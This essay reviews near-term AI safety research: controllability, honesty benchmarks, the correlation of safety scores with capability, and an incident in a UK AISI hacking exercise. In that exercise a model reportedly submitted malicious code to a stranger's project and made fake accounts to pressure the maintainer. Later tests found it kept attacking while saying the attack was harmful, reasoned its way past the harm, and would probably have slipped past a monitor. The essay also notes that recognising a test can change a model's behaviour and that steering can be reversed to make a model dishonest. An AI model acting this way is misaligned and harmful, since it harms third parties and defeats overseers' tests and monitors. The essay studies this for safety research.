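People already rely on language models for medical, legal and programming questions, where a wrong answer has consequences. Researchers can also test their ideas on these models now, which they can't do with systems that don't exist yet. For example, a few hundred conversations will give a first idea of whether a new method is better at keeping an assistant within a clinic's guidelines.

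Supporters also hope the methods will carry over to stronger models. Hase, in *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, wants people to be able to detect a model's bad reasoning or goals and fix them one at a time. He presents this as protection against misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. His own results suggest this kind of control is a long way off. In one test, he and his co-workers trained a model on 100,000 facts in which people's education predicted their occupation. They then taught it a new fact, such as that Grace Coates went to architecture school, and asked for her occupation. An ideal reasoner would answer "architect", but the model made the right change only 1% of the time.

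In a call for research proposals on the forum LessWrong, Evans argues for truthful and honest models. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts only what it believes. A model that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If the same model says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, it is truthful but not honest.

Evans argues that advanced systems may act in ways too complicated for people to evaluate. If such a system were honest, its trainers could ask it what its actions would lead to and use the answers when they reward it. They might also ask how it would behave in new situations. Evans admits that future models may know things people can't check and may hide their goals, and he claims only that it is "plausible" that we will learn something about them from current techniques.

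Schmaltz is more confident. He considers systems that reject unfamiliar cases both useful in themselves and steps towards a general system that would hardly ever need to reject anything. But his estimators could certify only about a tenth of a good model's answers on a three-word ordering task, so such a general system is still far off.

### Whether the goals would come with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) object that much safety research may produce only improvements that larger models would bring anyway. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

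To measure the problem, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most:

capability score = Σ (weight of each test × the model's standardised score on it)

This single number accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this number. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, and −100% means the most capable models did worst. They count anything under 40% as low. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

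| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that judges prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Coping with typing errors and altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration, by calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Resisting sycophancy | −66.8% |

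(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something it should refuse.)

The objection is therefore strong for truthfulness and for accidental changes in wording, and weak for hostile text. For calibration, its strength depends on the measure. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one assistant always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a difference due entirely to accuracy.

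Companies putting the most post-training into their strongest models can't fully explain these correlations, because pretrained models showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 69.7% on TruthfulQA.

Still, although a correlation shows that more capable models do better, it doesn't show that they do well enough for a clinic or that the improvement happened without deliberate work. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, assistants built from the same pretrained model differed widely in how well they followed instructions, depending on their later training. Companies have a commercial reason to do such work for requests that many customers make, but much less reason to do it for one clinic's guidelines.

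A forum post by the same group, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, recommends working on problems that scale doesn't solve. This is good advice for researchers whose results are five years away, but it doesn't help a clinic that has to answer patients this month.

Later findings have also changed the list of problems that scale doesn't solve. *BrokenMath* found that stronger models were less sycophantic about false theorems, the opposite of the 2024 result, though the two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Honesty therefore looks much less likely than Evans's other goal to come from scale alone.

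*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment tests among 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. Among models from the same company, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. An audit based on last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to what next year's models will need.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently, while those labelled "refusal" or "bias" often ranked them differently. This could be because refusal and bias each have several parts, but a researcher who improves a model's score on one of these benchmarks can't assume that its scores on the others will improve too.

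### Who holds the controls

Suppose the clinic's owners also sell an iron supplement. They tell the assistant to recommend it to anyone who feels tired and never to suggest a blood test. The owners are entitled to direct the assistant, so a perfectly controllable model would obey them, and a perfectly robust one would do so however the patient phrased the question.

Controllability and honesty conflict in some of the tests in MASK, an honesty benchmark. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one category of tests gives the model facts in the operator's prompt and encourages it to tell the user a false story, and another consists of requests for disinformation. A model that always complied would be highly controllable but would fail these tests.

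People can also use these methods to make models behave worse. Ren, Agarwal and their co-workers made models more honest by altering their internal representations. Anyone who can download a model's weights could probably make it more dishonest by reversing the sign of the alteration. The possible harm also grows with capability. *Safetywashing* gave models higher scores if they knew less that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These scores had correlations of −81% to −88% with capability, which means more capable models tended to know more of this information.

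Part of the answer is that developers and operators have different levels of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written specifications limit what an operator may ask, and those limits work only if the developer can control the model better than the operator can. The supplement seller is therefore a reason to want developers to have more control. More developer control doesn't help if the developer means harm, or if someone runs an open-weight model with no developer above them.

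Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would protect against some of these people. Hase and his colleagues deleted facts from a model's intermediate layers, but attackers could still recover up to 38% of them. A further defence cut this to 2.4%, which is low enough for leaked phone numbers but perhaps not for information about weapons.

Evans instead answers that widely available truthful systems could filter out other systems' lies. This would require people to choose the truthful system, but the study in *Science* found that people trusted sycophantic answers more.

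Making models harder to control wouldn't solve the problem either. A model that follows whoever argues longest can be misused by anyone, including people with no right to direct it. But the objection is partly about who gets to decide, and better engineering can't settle that.

### What obedience in a test shows

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 runs the model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world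 harm resulted.

The institute had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

The follow-up is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned to the moment before the attack, this time with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

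After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition worked far better than information about the victim, but not reliably.

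Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. This is a problem for Evans's proposal to learn how a model behaves by asking it questions, because a correct answer about harm did not predict the model's behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found the same gap between answers and behaviour in several other benchmarks, and reports that safety instructions in the prompt typically cut unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%.

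Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task. It often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

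They then ran 100 simulated scenarios several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. They may have better aims or be better at recognising a test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation matters more, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

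Supporters of near-term work can reply that a model which behaves well only when it recognises a test is not robust, because its behaviour changes between testing and use. On this view, the incident is a reason to study robustness to that change. Supporters can also point to limits outside the model, which hold whatever its aims are. Järviniemi and colleagues call for test environments in which a model couldn't do harm even if it tried. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard. They report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

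### What would count as being wrong

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. To test the claim that models become easier to control as they become more capable, even without work aimed at control, researchers could give extra control training to one of two copies of a model and compare them at equal capability. If the trained copy followed operators' instructions more reliably, and the next generation didn't catch up without similar training, the objection would fail. If later models caught up within months without the training, supporters would have to concede that the work had only made models controllable slightly sooner.

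Critics who worry about misuse should soften their objection if developers can make models better at following legitimate instructions while the models still refuse instructions to deceive at least as often as before. If compliance with both kinds of instruction keeps rising together, supporters should concede part of the objection.

The dispute about tests is the hardest to settle. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. That would normally put its true rate below about 1%, but the estimate holds only for situations that look the same to the model. Researchers could repeat the test without the cues that reveal it as one. If the attacks came back, supporters should change their minds. Doubters should change theirs if the rate stayed below about 1% and records of real use showed no similar attacks.
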